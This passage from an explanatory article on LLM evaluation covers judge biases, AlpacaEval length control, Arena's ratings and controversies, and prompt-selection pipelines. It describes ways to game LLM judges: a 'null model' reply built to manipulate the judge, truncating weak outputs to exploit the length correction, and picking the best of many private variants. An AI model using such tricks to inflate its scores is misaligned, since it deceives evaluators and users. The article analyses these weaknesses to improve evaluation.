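Zheng and colleagues also tested for position bias. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, then showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 percent of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46.2 percent and an early Claude model in only 23.8 percent. When the verdict changed, the judges mostly favoured whichever answer came first. The test was hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between such similar answers. Evaluators can ask for a verdict in both orders and count a disagreement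 as a tie. AlpacaEval instead randomises the order, which requires half as many verdicts, and the effect largely cancels out over hundreds of prompts.

Length bias doesn't average out across prompts, because a wordy model is wordy on most of them. The researchers took 23 answers containing numbered lists and had GPT-4 reword each list without adding any information. They then put the reworded list in front of the original, so the answer made every point twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude each preferred the padded version 91.3 percent of the time, and GPT-4 did so 8.7 percent of the time. GPT-4 evidently recognized plain repetition, but it may still have favored longer answers when the extra text was less obviously useless.

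The evidence for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own responses, was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percent higher than human graders did, and Claude gave itself one 25 percent higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they had too little data to tell whether the models showed self-preference. A controlled test is difficult because rewriting a response in another model's style may also change its quality.

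GPT-4 also graded mathematics poorly. In 20 trials with wrong answers, it accepted 14 as correct. The answers it was grading had apparently misled it, since it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. The failures fell to 6 when it worked through the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the answers and was then given that solution as a reference.

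### Controlling for length

AlpacaEval's developers did not correct for length at first, because human graders also preferred longer responses. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could raise their scores by making their models write more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, measured the effect by telling models to answer either as concisely or in as much detail as possible.

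| Model and type of win rate | Concise | Standard | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, original | 22.9% | 50.0% | 64.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, length-controlled | 41.9% | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Claude 2.1, original | 9.2% | 15.7% | 24.4% |
| Claude 2.1, length-controlled | 18.2% | 25.3% | 30.3% |

One sentence of instruction could move GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate against its own standard responses by more than 40 points. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would have been if the two models had written responses of equal length. It does this by fitting a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

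P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh((Lₘ − L_b) / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ],

where logistic(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), m is the tested model, b is the reference model and x is the prompt. The difference between the θ values measures how much better one model is in general. Lₘ and L_b are the lengths of the two responses, s is the standard deviation of the difference in length, and φ measures how strongly that difference affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so an extra paragraph counts for less when a response is already much longer. The last term allows for prompts that the reference model finds unusually hard or easy, with γₓ measuring the difficulty and ψ each model's sensitivity to it.

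After fitting the regression, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average over x of logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ].

Suppose a model is exactly as good as the reference, but its longer responses add 0.6 inside the brackets. The judge would then prefer it about 65 percent of the time, since logistic(0.6) is 0.65. Without the length term, its win rate would be 50 percent.

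The correction raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. A bootstrap test of the improvement gave a p-value of 0.07, so the gain might be partly luck. Some models' rankings changed a lot. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short responses, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8 to 30.2 percent. Open models trained on preference data fell the most, which fits the idea that their developers had benefited from the judge's bias toward longer responses.

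Correcting win rates for length can create a new way to cheat. Someone could cut a model's weak responses to a few characters and leave the good ones intact, so that the regression attributes the losses to brevity. When Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues did this to GPT-4's outputs, the uncorrected win rate was 3.7 percent, but a simple length correction raised it to 25.9 percent. They added a penalty to limit the regression's reliance on length, which lowered the figure to 12.2 percent, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

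There is also a case against removing the effect of length entirely, since a response with three more useful handwriting exercises is both longer and better. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* divides what judges reward into "desirability", qualities such as correctness and consistency that don't depend on length, and "information mass", the amount of information, which does. The regression adjusts only for length, so it can't separate useful information from padding. It is probably still worth using on a leaderboard, where developers have a strong incentive to pad, but developers may learn something about completeness from the original win rate.

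### A reply that answers nothing

Length control does not prevent deliberate cheating. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) describes a "null model" that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. It achieved a length-controlled win rate of 86.5 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0. It also scored 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench and 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, another benchmark with an LLM judge.

The result shows that a high win rate alone is not evidence that a model answered anything. Using more prompts wouldn't help, because the same trick works on each of them. But the researchers designed the reply to manipulate the judge, so the result doesn't mean that ordinary bad answers win. Honest developers' scores are still worth something, since their close match with users' votes would otherwise be hard to explain.

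Anyone who read a few of the null model's replies would notice the problem at once, but *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* warns that a cheater could use a language model to write less suspicious replies. A leaderboard that accepts outputs from strangers therefore needs a check that doesn't rely on the judge, such as a person reading a sample.

### Confident answers from imitation models

A model can also win comparisons without anyone intending to cheat. In early 2023, many developers trained small open models on ChatGPT's responses, and some reported that these models were nearly as good as ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*. They built imitation models by tuning GPT-2 and two sizes of LLaMA, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on a large collection of ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.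 About 70 crowdworkers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70 percent of the best imitation model's responses as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

However, the imitation training didn't improve scores on tests with answer keys, including tests of coding and general knowledge. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA's score fell from 20 percent to 15 percent, while ChatGPT scored 31 percent. When the researchers trained the same model on ChatGPT's answers to similar questions, its score rose to 27 percent. Imitation could therefore teach a narrow skill, but broad imitation didn't pass on ChatGPT's general knowledge.

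The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the untuned LLaMA also did so only 13 percent of the time, while the most heavily trained imitation model did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent for a second response from ChatGPT itself. The share of responses with an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. In one example, the imitation model gave a completely wrong explanation of the difference between two machine-learning algorithms in a tidy list.

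The raters were partly right. The imitation models usually did what the prompt asked, which was an improvement because the untuned models often didn't. But crowdworkers without specialist knowledge could easily miss factual errors, and GPT-4's judgments of the responses showed the same pattern. An LLM judge that agrees with such raters may be making the same mistakes.

*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) found a similar gap between AlpacaEval and other tests, though it was more positive about imitation. The study compared copies of the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA trained on different datasets. Training on worked reasoning examples raised the model's score on school mathematics from 14.5 to 40.0 percent, but its AlpacaEval win rate was only 6.0 percent. Training on user-shared conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots raised the mathematics score to just 27.0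 percent, but the win rate was 70.5 percent. These conversations also raised the MMLU score from 42.3 to 49.3 percent, so imitation data seems able to teach some skills as well as style, though a win rate doesn't show which skills.

Across the datasets, the win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of different tokens (words or parts of words) in a response. The researchers doubted that GPT-4 was only counting different tokens, and the datasets with long, varied responses may also have been better in other ways. Human ratings gave clearer evidence of a problem. Eighteen researchers and students marked whether each response was acceptable, meaning that it answered the request without significant errors or repetition. A 65-billion-parameter model trained on human-written data gave acceptable responses more often than a 7-billion-parameter model trained partly on GPT outputs,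 but the smaller model scored higher on AlpacaEval, 48.6 to 43.4 percent. People who need reliable responses may care more about the human ratings.

### AlpacaEval in 2025 and 2026

AlpacaEval's official leaderboard no longer covers the strongest models. Its maintainers last updated it on 27 December 2024, according to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a guide by the software company Klu. They added GPT-4.1 as an optional judge in August 2025, but scores from different judges aren't comparable. A current frontier model should also beat the reference model, GPT-4 Turbo, on most simple requests, which would leave little room to separate the best models.

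Researchers still use the benchmark to compare small models. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025) used it to help compare hundreds of training runs on models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. It used the original version, with text-davinci-003 as the reference and GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and also ran MT-Bench with Llama-3.3-70B as the judge. AlpacaEval's documentation recommends the benchmark for a similar purpose, quick comparisons during development, rather than for deciding whether to release a model. Every run had the same prompts, reference and judge, so the win rates can usefully be compared within the study, but they should not be compared with those on the old leaderboard.

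The Self-Instruct tasks are also still used on their own. In *REFINE-AF* (2025), a study of another way to generate training instructions, the researchers graded responses to all 252 tasks by hand, using the sample outputs as a guide. They gave the same reason as the Self-Instruct paper, that neither automatic metrics nor ordinary crowdworkers could judge such varied work.

LLM judges have become much cheaper. In AlpacaEval's own comparison, Llama 3 70B agreed with the human majority 67.5 percent of the time, close to GPT-4's 69.2 percent, and cost 40 cents per thousand comparisons instead of $13.60. It also preferred the longer response more often, 79 percent of the time against 68 percent for GPT-4. Lower prices make it practical to repeat an evaluation or use several models as judges, but combining judges does not remove a bias toward long answers that they all share.

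Language models still had difficulty judging correctness in 2024. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests whether judges can pick the correct response from a difficult pair. GPT-4o scored 56.57 percent, not far above guessing, even when prompted to write its own answer first. Current models solve much harder problems, so they should catch many errors that GPT-4o missed. But better problem-solving may not be enough, because the early GPT-4 accepted wrong answers to problems it could solve.

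Researchers are still working to reduce bias and inconsistency in language-model judges. *FairJudge* (2026) proposes a judge meant to reduce both, and cites surveys that list robustness and generalization as open challenges. It also describes judges, such as Prometheus, that are built to follow an explicit rubric instead of stating a general preference.

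## Arena: rankings from users' votes on their own prompts

Arena is a public website where people can use leading models for free. Its votes come from these users, whereas AlpacaEval's come from a language model. Researchers at UC Berkeley opened the site in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and then Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. By June 2026, users had submitted more than 10 million votes, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026).

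A visitor types any prompt, and the site shows responses from two models, labelled Model A and Model B. The visitor can keep chatting with both, then picks a winner, calls a tie or marks both responses as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out that this prevents visitors from judging a model by its reputation. Chiang and colleagues asked for comparisons instead of scores because so many strangers would never use the same scoring scale.

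The site chooses which models to compare, and Chiang and colleagues proposed favouring the pairs whose results are most uncertain. In a simulation based on past votes, estimating the models' win rates against each other to the same precision took 4,400 votes with this rule and 6,800 with random pairing.

### From votes to ratings

Models on Arena face different opponents, so a plain win rate would reward a model for meeting weak ones. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each model a strength, ξ, and assumes that

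P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_B − ξ_A)).

The software looks for the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives less weight to votes on pairs that the site shows often, so that a common pairing doesn't dominate the result. Only differences in strength matter, which leaves Arena free to choose a convenient scale:

rating = (400 / ln 10) × ξ + constant.

The first formula then becomes

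P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400)).

This scale comes from the Elo system used in chess, and a lead of 400 points means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Arena originally used Elo itself, which updates the ratings after every game. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) explains that the order of the games strongly affects Elo scores. The Bradley-Terry fit instead uses all the votes at once.

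The rating model can also predict the result between two language models that users never compared. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 points above C, A should beat B 64 percent of the time and C 76 percent. This greatly reduces the number of votes needed, but it assumes that strength is a single quantity. A language model that is excellent at code and poor at poetry doesn't fit that assumption well.

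In the week of 16 to 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the overall ranking with 1527 points, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. Gemini 4 Neon was third with 1513, and Moonshot's Kimi K3, the highest-placed Chinese model, was 22nd with 1488. Carbon's 14-point lead over Neon means it should win 1 / (1 + 10^(−14/400)), or about 52 percent, of their comparisons. It should beat Kimi K3, which is 39 points and 21 places behind, about 56 percent of the time, a preference that a user might not notice in a week of ordinary use.

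These percentages count a tie as half a win. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) also does this in its analysis of Arena votes, and it drops votes for "both are bad". A rating calculated this way does not reflect how often people disliked both responses.

### Margins of error and the current standings

A rating based on a few thousand votes depends partly on chance, and the bootstrap is a standard way to measure how much. Given, say, 200,000 votes, the software draws 200,000 from them at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so some votes appear more than once and others not at all. It then refits the ratings, and repeats the whole process many times. If the middle 95 percent of a model's refitted ratings fall between 1504 and 1522, that range is a simple 95 percent confidence interval.

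Chiang and colleagues tested a variant called the pivot bootstrap, which reflects the range around the original rating:

lower limit = 2 × rating − (97.5th percentile of refitted ratings)

upper limit = 2 × rating − (2.5th percentile of refitted ratings).

Arena compared two ways of computing confidence intervals for its leaderboard and adopted the one based on "sandwich" standard errors because its intervals were narrower when there were many votes. The sandwich formula estimates the uncertainty directly and remains valid in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry model doesn't describe the votes exactly.

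IT之家 gives these standings for the following week, 23 to 29 November. The words in brackets are the models' settings.

| Position | Model | Rating | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1527 ± 10 | 4,255 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1520 ± 5 | 28,856 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1512 ± 8 | 5,611 |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1512 ± 6 | 17,102 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1507 ± 6 | 18,959 |
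| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1504 ± 4 | 45,277 |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1503 ± 3 | 84,109 |
| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1502 ± 8 | 5,842 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1502 ± 5 | 22,920 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1501 ± 4 | 64,030 |

Chiang and colleagues proposed a more cautious ranking, in which a model's rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above its own. With the margins in the table, the first four models would share first place and the next five would share third.

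The ranking also depends on the task. Claude Fable 5.2 is eighth overall but first in Arena's web development ranking. OpenAI has no model in the overall top ten but four in the web development top ten. Souissi (2026) also found in *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* that OpenAI's models did better on standardized tests than in human preferences.

### Who votes, and on what

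Because visitors bring their own questions, Arena needs no reference answers and no fixed set of prompts that could leak into training data. The questions are also varied. When Chiang and colleagues sorted them into 600 topics, the largest made up about 1 percent of the total. Some topics separate models much better than others. On samples of 30 prompts, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, GPT-4 beat Llama-2-70B 96.7 percent of the time on programming games in Python but only 53.3 percent of the time on film recommendations. A model's rating therefore depends on what visitors ask about.

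Some Arena prompts are repeats. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 197,217 single-turn conversations from November 2024 to April 2025. Removing duplicates and near-duplicates eliminated an average of 20 percent of each month's prompts, and 7.3 percent of December's prompts were submitted again word for word in January. The mix of languages has also changed, with the share of prompts not in English rising from 23.9 percent in April 2023 to 43.5 percent in January 2025.

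Arena did not select voters to represent the wider public, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. One release of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Arena also limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which excluded long documents. An insurer that wants a model to summarise claim files would learn little from Arena's votes.

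Voters can also miss mistakes. Chiang and colleagues had two graduate students recheck 160 battles between GPT-4 Turbo and weaker models, spending three to five minutes on each and looking up the facts. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers attributed most of the gap to voters overlooking errors. These missed errors made GPT-4 Turbo's lead look smaller than it was. Voters preferred it to Llama-2-13B in 81 percent of battles, while the students preferred it in 89 and 87 percent.

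Arena doesn't ask voters why they preferred a response, and each extra question would probably reduce the number of votes. *DSArena* (2026), a similar platform for data-analysis reports, does collect voters' reasons. Arena's public data also don't identify voters, so outsiders can't tell how many people cast the votes. If voters have become more demanding, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber* argues, the ratings may not show it, because the same voter judges both responses in a battle.

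Voters can also manipulate the rankings deliberately. Singh and colleagues cite studies in which attackers worked out which model had written a response and then voted for their favourite. Arena limits the number of votes per IP address and looks for odd voting patterns. In an early test on 25 anomalous and 25 normal users, the stricter setting of Chiang and colleagues' detector flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were anomalous, and missed the other 12 anomalous users.

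### Style control

Preference votes reward responses that seem helpful and do much less to enforce accuracy, according to *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026), a study of leaderboards. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluation data, makes the harshest version of this criticism. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 percent of them. In one battle, the winning response contained a made-up line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge AI competes with Arena for customers, and its staff's disagreement doesn't prove that the voters were wrong, especially when two responses were about equally good. But the criticism has some basis, since voters in Chiang and colleagues' study also missed factual errors.

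In August 2024, Arena's researchers introduced style control, which resembles AlpacaEval's correction for length. They added four terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(ξ_A − ξ_B) + β₁z₁ + β₂z₂ + β₃z₃ + β₄z₄].

Each z measures how much more of one feature (length, headings, bold text or lists) response A has than response B, and the matching β measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. As in AlpacaEval's correction, the adjusted ratings leave out these extra terms and use only ξ.

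Length mattered far more than the other three. In the first adjusted rankings, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Arena made the adjusted ranking its default in 2025. The adjustment can remove only the effects of features the researchers count, so a model can still gain from flattery or a confident tone. It may also penalise useful formatting, since a recipe, for example, is easier to follow as a list.

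### Meta's 27 private variants

In early April 2025, Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick entered Arena's ranking in second place. Users were puzzled because the model they could download didn't seem good enough for that rank. According to the press report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had entered a different version, "optimized for conversationality". In an example from Surge AI, this version answered a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis.

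Arena said in a statement that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customized model (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its rules for developers.

Later that month, Singh and colleagues reported that Meta had tested many more versions. They had collected battles from the site between January and March 2025 and asked each anonymous model who had made it. By this method, which can misattribute some models, they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories on the main leaderboard. Developers could see each variant's score, release the one they liked best and leave the other scores unpublished.

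Choosing the highest of several scores introduces a bias even if all the variants are equally good. Each measured rating is the true strength plus some luck, and the highest one probably had good luck:

E[max(r₁, …, r_N)] > E[r_k], for N of at least 2,

where r_k is the measured rating of variant k. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a small image-reading model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

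The identical copies had margins of about 20 points, so a 17-point difference is unremarkable. If those margins are 95 percent intervals, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. A much larger gain would require real differences between the variants. The paper's simulation doesn't resolve the question, because one passage reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants and another reports about 50 points from 20. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejects the figure of 100 points and says the numbers in the original plot are unrelated to Chatbot Arena.

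Arena also replied that it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. If that score comes from new votes, luck in the private tests doesn't inflate it. But the developer still knows which of 27 variants Arena's voters liked best, and that may not be the most accurate one. Willison objected that the reply avoided this point, since private testing gives companies a reason to tune models for the leaderboard and hides the results of their other attempts.

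### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers who run their own models also receive the prompts that Arena sends them. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4 percent of all the data and Google 19.2 percent, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7 percent. Some models appeared much more often than others. A Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34 percent of battles on its busiest day, compared with 3.3 percent for a model from the start-up Reka.

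LMArena disputes the claim that open models were neglected and puts their share at 40.9 percent. It says the paper gives 8.8 percent, a figure that leaves out models such as Llama and Gemma. But the paper reports those separately, as open-weight models, at 29.7 percent. Adding its 8.9 percent for fully open-source models gives 38.6 percent, close to LMArena's number. The two sides nearly agree on the total and disagree only about whether it is fair that a few companies get such a large share.

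To find out how much training on Arena data might help, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users, with GPT-4o as judge.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate against Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
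|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The researchers conclude that the gains are specific to Arena and don't carry over to general ability. The first claim is plausible, but MMLU is a weak test of the second, because a model can get better at open-ended requests without improving on conventional benchmarks, as InstructGPT did. Open-ended requests from outside Arena would have been a better test. Whether or not the gains carry over, a company with more of the Arena data has an advantage on the leaderboard.

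Arena had also nearly stopped showing 205 of the 243 public models in the study, though its code listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of the models that remain. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues gave four models different strengths on two tasks and changed the mix of tasks halfway through. Retiring one model at that point changed the final ranking, because its old results no longer reflected what users were asking. Arena needs to retire old models to make room for new ones, but uneven or unannounced removals make the ratings harder to trust.

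Most of the paper's lead authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that one of those models appeared less often than its rivals. They disclose this. They recommend that Arena publish the scores of all tested variants, limit each company to testing about three at a time, and apply the same rules for sampling and removal to everyone. The Decoder reported that Arena was considering some of the proposals, including a fairer way to choose which models users see.

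### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

In September 2025 Arena began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analysis based on its users' votes. By June 2026 annualized revenue had reached $100 million, more than three times the December figure, according to Constantin. Customers pay for what they use, so this income could fall quickly. Sacra, an investment research firm, infers from the rapid growth that early revenue came from a few large customers, mainly leading AI laboratories and big enterprises. Investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026. By October the valuation had risen to $3.1 billion, with a new funding round of $200 million, as Forbes Greece's *Arena* (2026) reported.

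Some of Arena's customers are therefore companies whose models it ranks. TechCrunch raised this conflict in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*. The founders' answer is "structural neutrality". TBPN Digest's *LM Arena raises $150M at $1.7B valuation* (2026) gives the commercial argument that if a laboratory could buy first place, even for hundreds of millions of dollars, nobody would value the rankings and Arena would have nothing to sell. Arena's published policy adds that anyone can audit the leaderboard, because LMArena has released its ranking code and data from the site.

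The commercial argument is convincing about outright bribery, which would put the whole company at risk for one customer, but less convincing about favours that outsiders can't easily see, such as more private tests or more frequent appearances. Singh and colleagues found inequalities in both before the paid service existed, so payment can't have caused them, but Arena now has a financial reason to keep its largest customers happy. The service may also help customers tune their models to voters' tastes without anyone breaking a rule.

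Singh and colleagues found that Arena removes private battles from the data it releases, so an auditor could recalculate the published ratings but not learn how many variants a company had tried first. Publishing that number beside each rating would let readers judge how much selection was involved.

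## A pipeline for building domain-specific sets from existing prompts

Arena's users have supplied many real prompts as well as votes. An evaluator can reuse the prompts and have a language model judge the responses instead of waiting for new votes. But a random sample of these prompts would include many greetings and trivia questions, which good models all handle well, and few questions about law or medicine. In 2024, two groups of researchers built pipelines (fixed series of mostly automatic steps) for choosing more useful prompts from existing collections.

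### How BenchBuilder finds hard prompts

Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) describe BenchBuilder, the pipeline behind Arena-Hard, in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*. They started with 200,000 Chatbot Arena prompts and removed duplicates, multi-turn conversations, and non-English prompts. A model then converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Clustering software used the embeddings to sort the prompts into about 4,000 topics.

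Next, GPT-4 Turbo checked every prompt for seven qualities: specificity, domain knowledge, complexity, problem-solving, creativity, technical accuracy and real-world application. A prompt's score is the number of qualities it has. "Yo, what up my brother" scored 0, a question about who was US president in 1975 scored 4, and a request for a program that counts the faces in a video scored 7. The researchers dropped prompts that scored below 6 and topics that averaged below 5. They then took two prompts from each of 250 randomly chosen topics, for a total of 500. The scoring cost about $500, while the 500 expert-written questions in GPQA, a multiple-choice test, cost more than $120,000.

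To grade a model, GPT-4 Turbo compares its responses with those of an early GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then gives a verdict on a five-point scale. It judges each pair of responses in both orders, which produces 1,000 verdicts in total and costs about $20. The Bradley-Terry model, which Arena also uses, turns the verdicts into scores.

Prompt selection made a large difference. Li and colleagues ranked 20 models with Arena-Hard and with two random samples of 500 Arena prompts. Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.947 with Chatbot Arena's, compared with 0.647 and 0.725 for the random samples. With prompts from WildChat, a public log of ChatGPT conversations, 250 selected prompts gave a correlation of 0.915 and 250 random ones gave 0.455. The judge and the scoring formula stayed the same, so the improvement came from the choice of prompts.

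A random sample of Arena's prompts predicts Arena's own ranking less well than a selected sample does. This is probably because both responses to an easy prompt are often fine, so the judge's choice depends on style or chance. Arena can average this out over many thousands of votes, but a set of 500 prompts is too small to do so.

However, the scoring favours technical prompts. A request for a condolence letter needs neither technical accuracy nor systematic problem-solving, so it can score at most 5 out of 7 and is always excluded, even if the letter is hard to write well. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their seven qualities may create this bias. Topics like game development and mathematical proofs scored near the top, while "Flirty Texting Strategies" scored near the bottom.

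### Four measures of a benchmark

Li and colleagues also proposed ways to measure how good a benchmark is. Separability is the share of model pairs that the benchmark can confidently tell apart:

separability = (pairs whose 95% confidence intervals do not overlap) / (all pairs).

Agreement with confidence intervals compares the benchmark's ranking of models with a reference ranking, here Chatbot Arena's. A pair of models scores 1 if both rankings separate the models and order them the same way, −1 if both separate them but in opposite orders, and 0 if either ranking fails to separate them. The final agreement is the average score over all pairs.

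The Spearman correlation looks only at the order of the models. If d is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of n models, then

Spearman correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1)).

The Brier score also takes account of how confident the benchmark is. For each pair of models, bootstrapping gives a probability P that the first model is worse than the second. O is 1 if the reference agrees that it is worse, and 0 otherwise. Then

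Brier score = average over pairs of (P − O)².

Lower scores are better. A 90 percent forecast adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, while always answering 50 percent gives 0.25.

Li and colleagues compared three benchmarks on 20 models.

| Measure | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 (length-controlled) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | 87.4% | 83.2% | 22.6% |
| Agreement with confidence intervals | 90.9% | 82.5% | 26.6% |
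| Spearman correlation | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.899 |
| Brier score | 0.069 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

MT-Bench shows why correlation alone isn't enough to judge a benchmark. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its margins of error were so wide that fewer than a quarter of the pairs could be separated with confidence.

The agreement figures don't quite fit their definition. A pair of models that the benchmark fails to separate scores 0, so agreement should never exceed separability, yet Arena-Hard has 90.9 percent agreement and 87.4 percent separability. The researchers must have averaged over fewer pairs, perhaps only those that Chatbot Arena separates. The paper's headline figure of 98.6 percent agreement comes from a more favourable comparison, which uses only Arena's votes on hard English prompts and adjusts both rankings for length and formatting.

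### Sorting prompts into fields and languages

Raju, Jain and colleagues (2024) report in *Constructing Domain-Specific Evaluation Sets for LLM-as-a-judge* that coding prompts are heavily over-represented in Arena-Hard. AlpacaEval consists mostly of general requests, and both sets are entirely in English. Raju and colleagues wanted a set with enough prompts in several fields and languages to score each one separately.

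Raju and colleagues pooled prompts from 13 public datasets, including Chatbot Arena conversations, legal questions from Reddit, questions about biomedical research, financial questions and a multilingual collection called Aya. The pool is not purely open-ended, because some of the datasets, such as MMLU and the mathematics problems in GSM8K, are tests with answer keys. Some of it has also been public long enough for models to have trained on it. They point out that anyone can rerun the pipeline to get fresh prompts, but this only reduces contamination if the source datasets are also new.

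The researchers then embedded a sample of the pool. They chose 13 categories: five subjects (finance, law, medicine, mathematics and coding) and eight languages (Arabic, Hungarian, Japanese, Russian, Serbian, Slovenian, Thai and Turkish). They labelled a set of seed prompts by hand and used these to train a k-nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a new prompt by finding the k seed prompts with the closest embeddings and counting their labels. They tried several values of k on held-out prompts, and 40 worked best.

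Suppose 30 of a prompt's 40 neighbours are about law and 10 are about finance. The classifier then gives law a probability of 0.75 and finance 0.25. Entropy measures how divided the neighbours are:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … + p₁₃ ln p₁₃),

where each p is the probability of one category, and categories with no neighbours add nothing. Prompts with an entropy above 1.5 go into a fourteenth category, "general". With natural logarithms, the example has an entropy of 0.56, so the prompt stays in law. If the neighbours were divided equally among five categories, the entropy would be 1.61 and the prompt would go to "general".

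Each prompt gets only one label. A question in Hungarian about inheritance law has to count as either Hungarian or law, so the set can't show how well a model answers legal questions in Hungarian.

Raju and colleagues then drew 100 prompts from each category, because a random sample would have reproduced the pool's uneven proportions. They removed prompts longer than 5,000 words, which might not fit in the judge's input, and read the rest to remove nonsense and other poor prompts. Small categories gave erratic win rates in early tests, so they added prompts to any category with fewer than about 90 to 100. The final set has 1,573 prompts, an average of 112 per category. Unlike BenchBuilder, the pipeline does not select for difficulty.

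### Two changes to the judge's instructions

Raju and colleagues used GPT-4o as both the judge and the reference model. They started with MT-Bench's instructions for the judge and changed them after noticing two kinds of bad verdict.

When a prompt asked for an explanation in Hungarian of the economy, the judge could prefer a detailed English answer with bullet points to a short answer in Hungarian. The new instructions tell the judge to consider whether a response is in the language the user wanted.

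The other concerned code, where GPT-4o tended to prefer answers with long explanations even when the code itself was worse. Verbose models therefore beat models that wrote better code, so the researchers instructed GPT-4o to focus on correctness instead of style.

Both changes are sensible, but the correctness change applies to every prompt, not just coding. The instructions first list helpfulness, depth and creativity as criteria, then limit the judge to correctness. That could be confusing for a request such as a wedding speech, where correctness hardly matters. Raju and colleagues don't report how much either change affected the verdicts.

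### Thirty-eight pairs against thirty-six

The researchers tested the set on ten models, from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet down to Llama 3 8B, and compared it with other benchmarks, again using Chatbot Arena as the reference.

| Benchmark | Separability | Agreement with confidence intervals | Spearman correlation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
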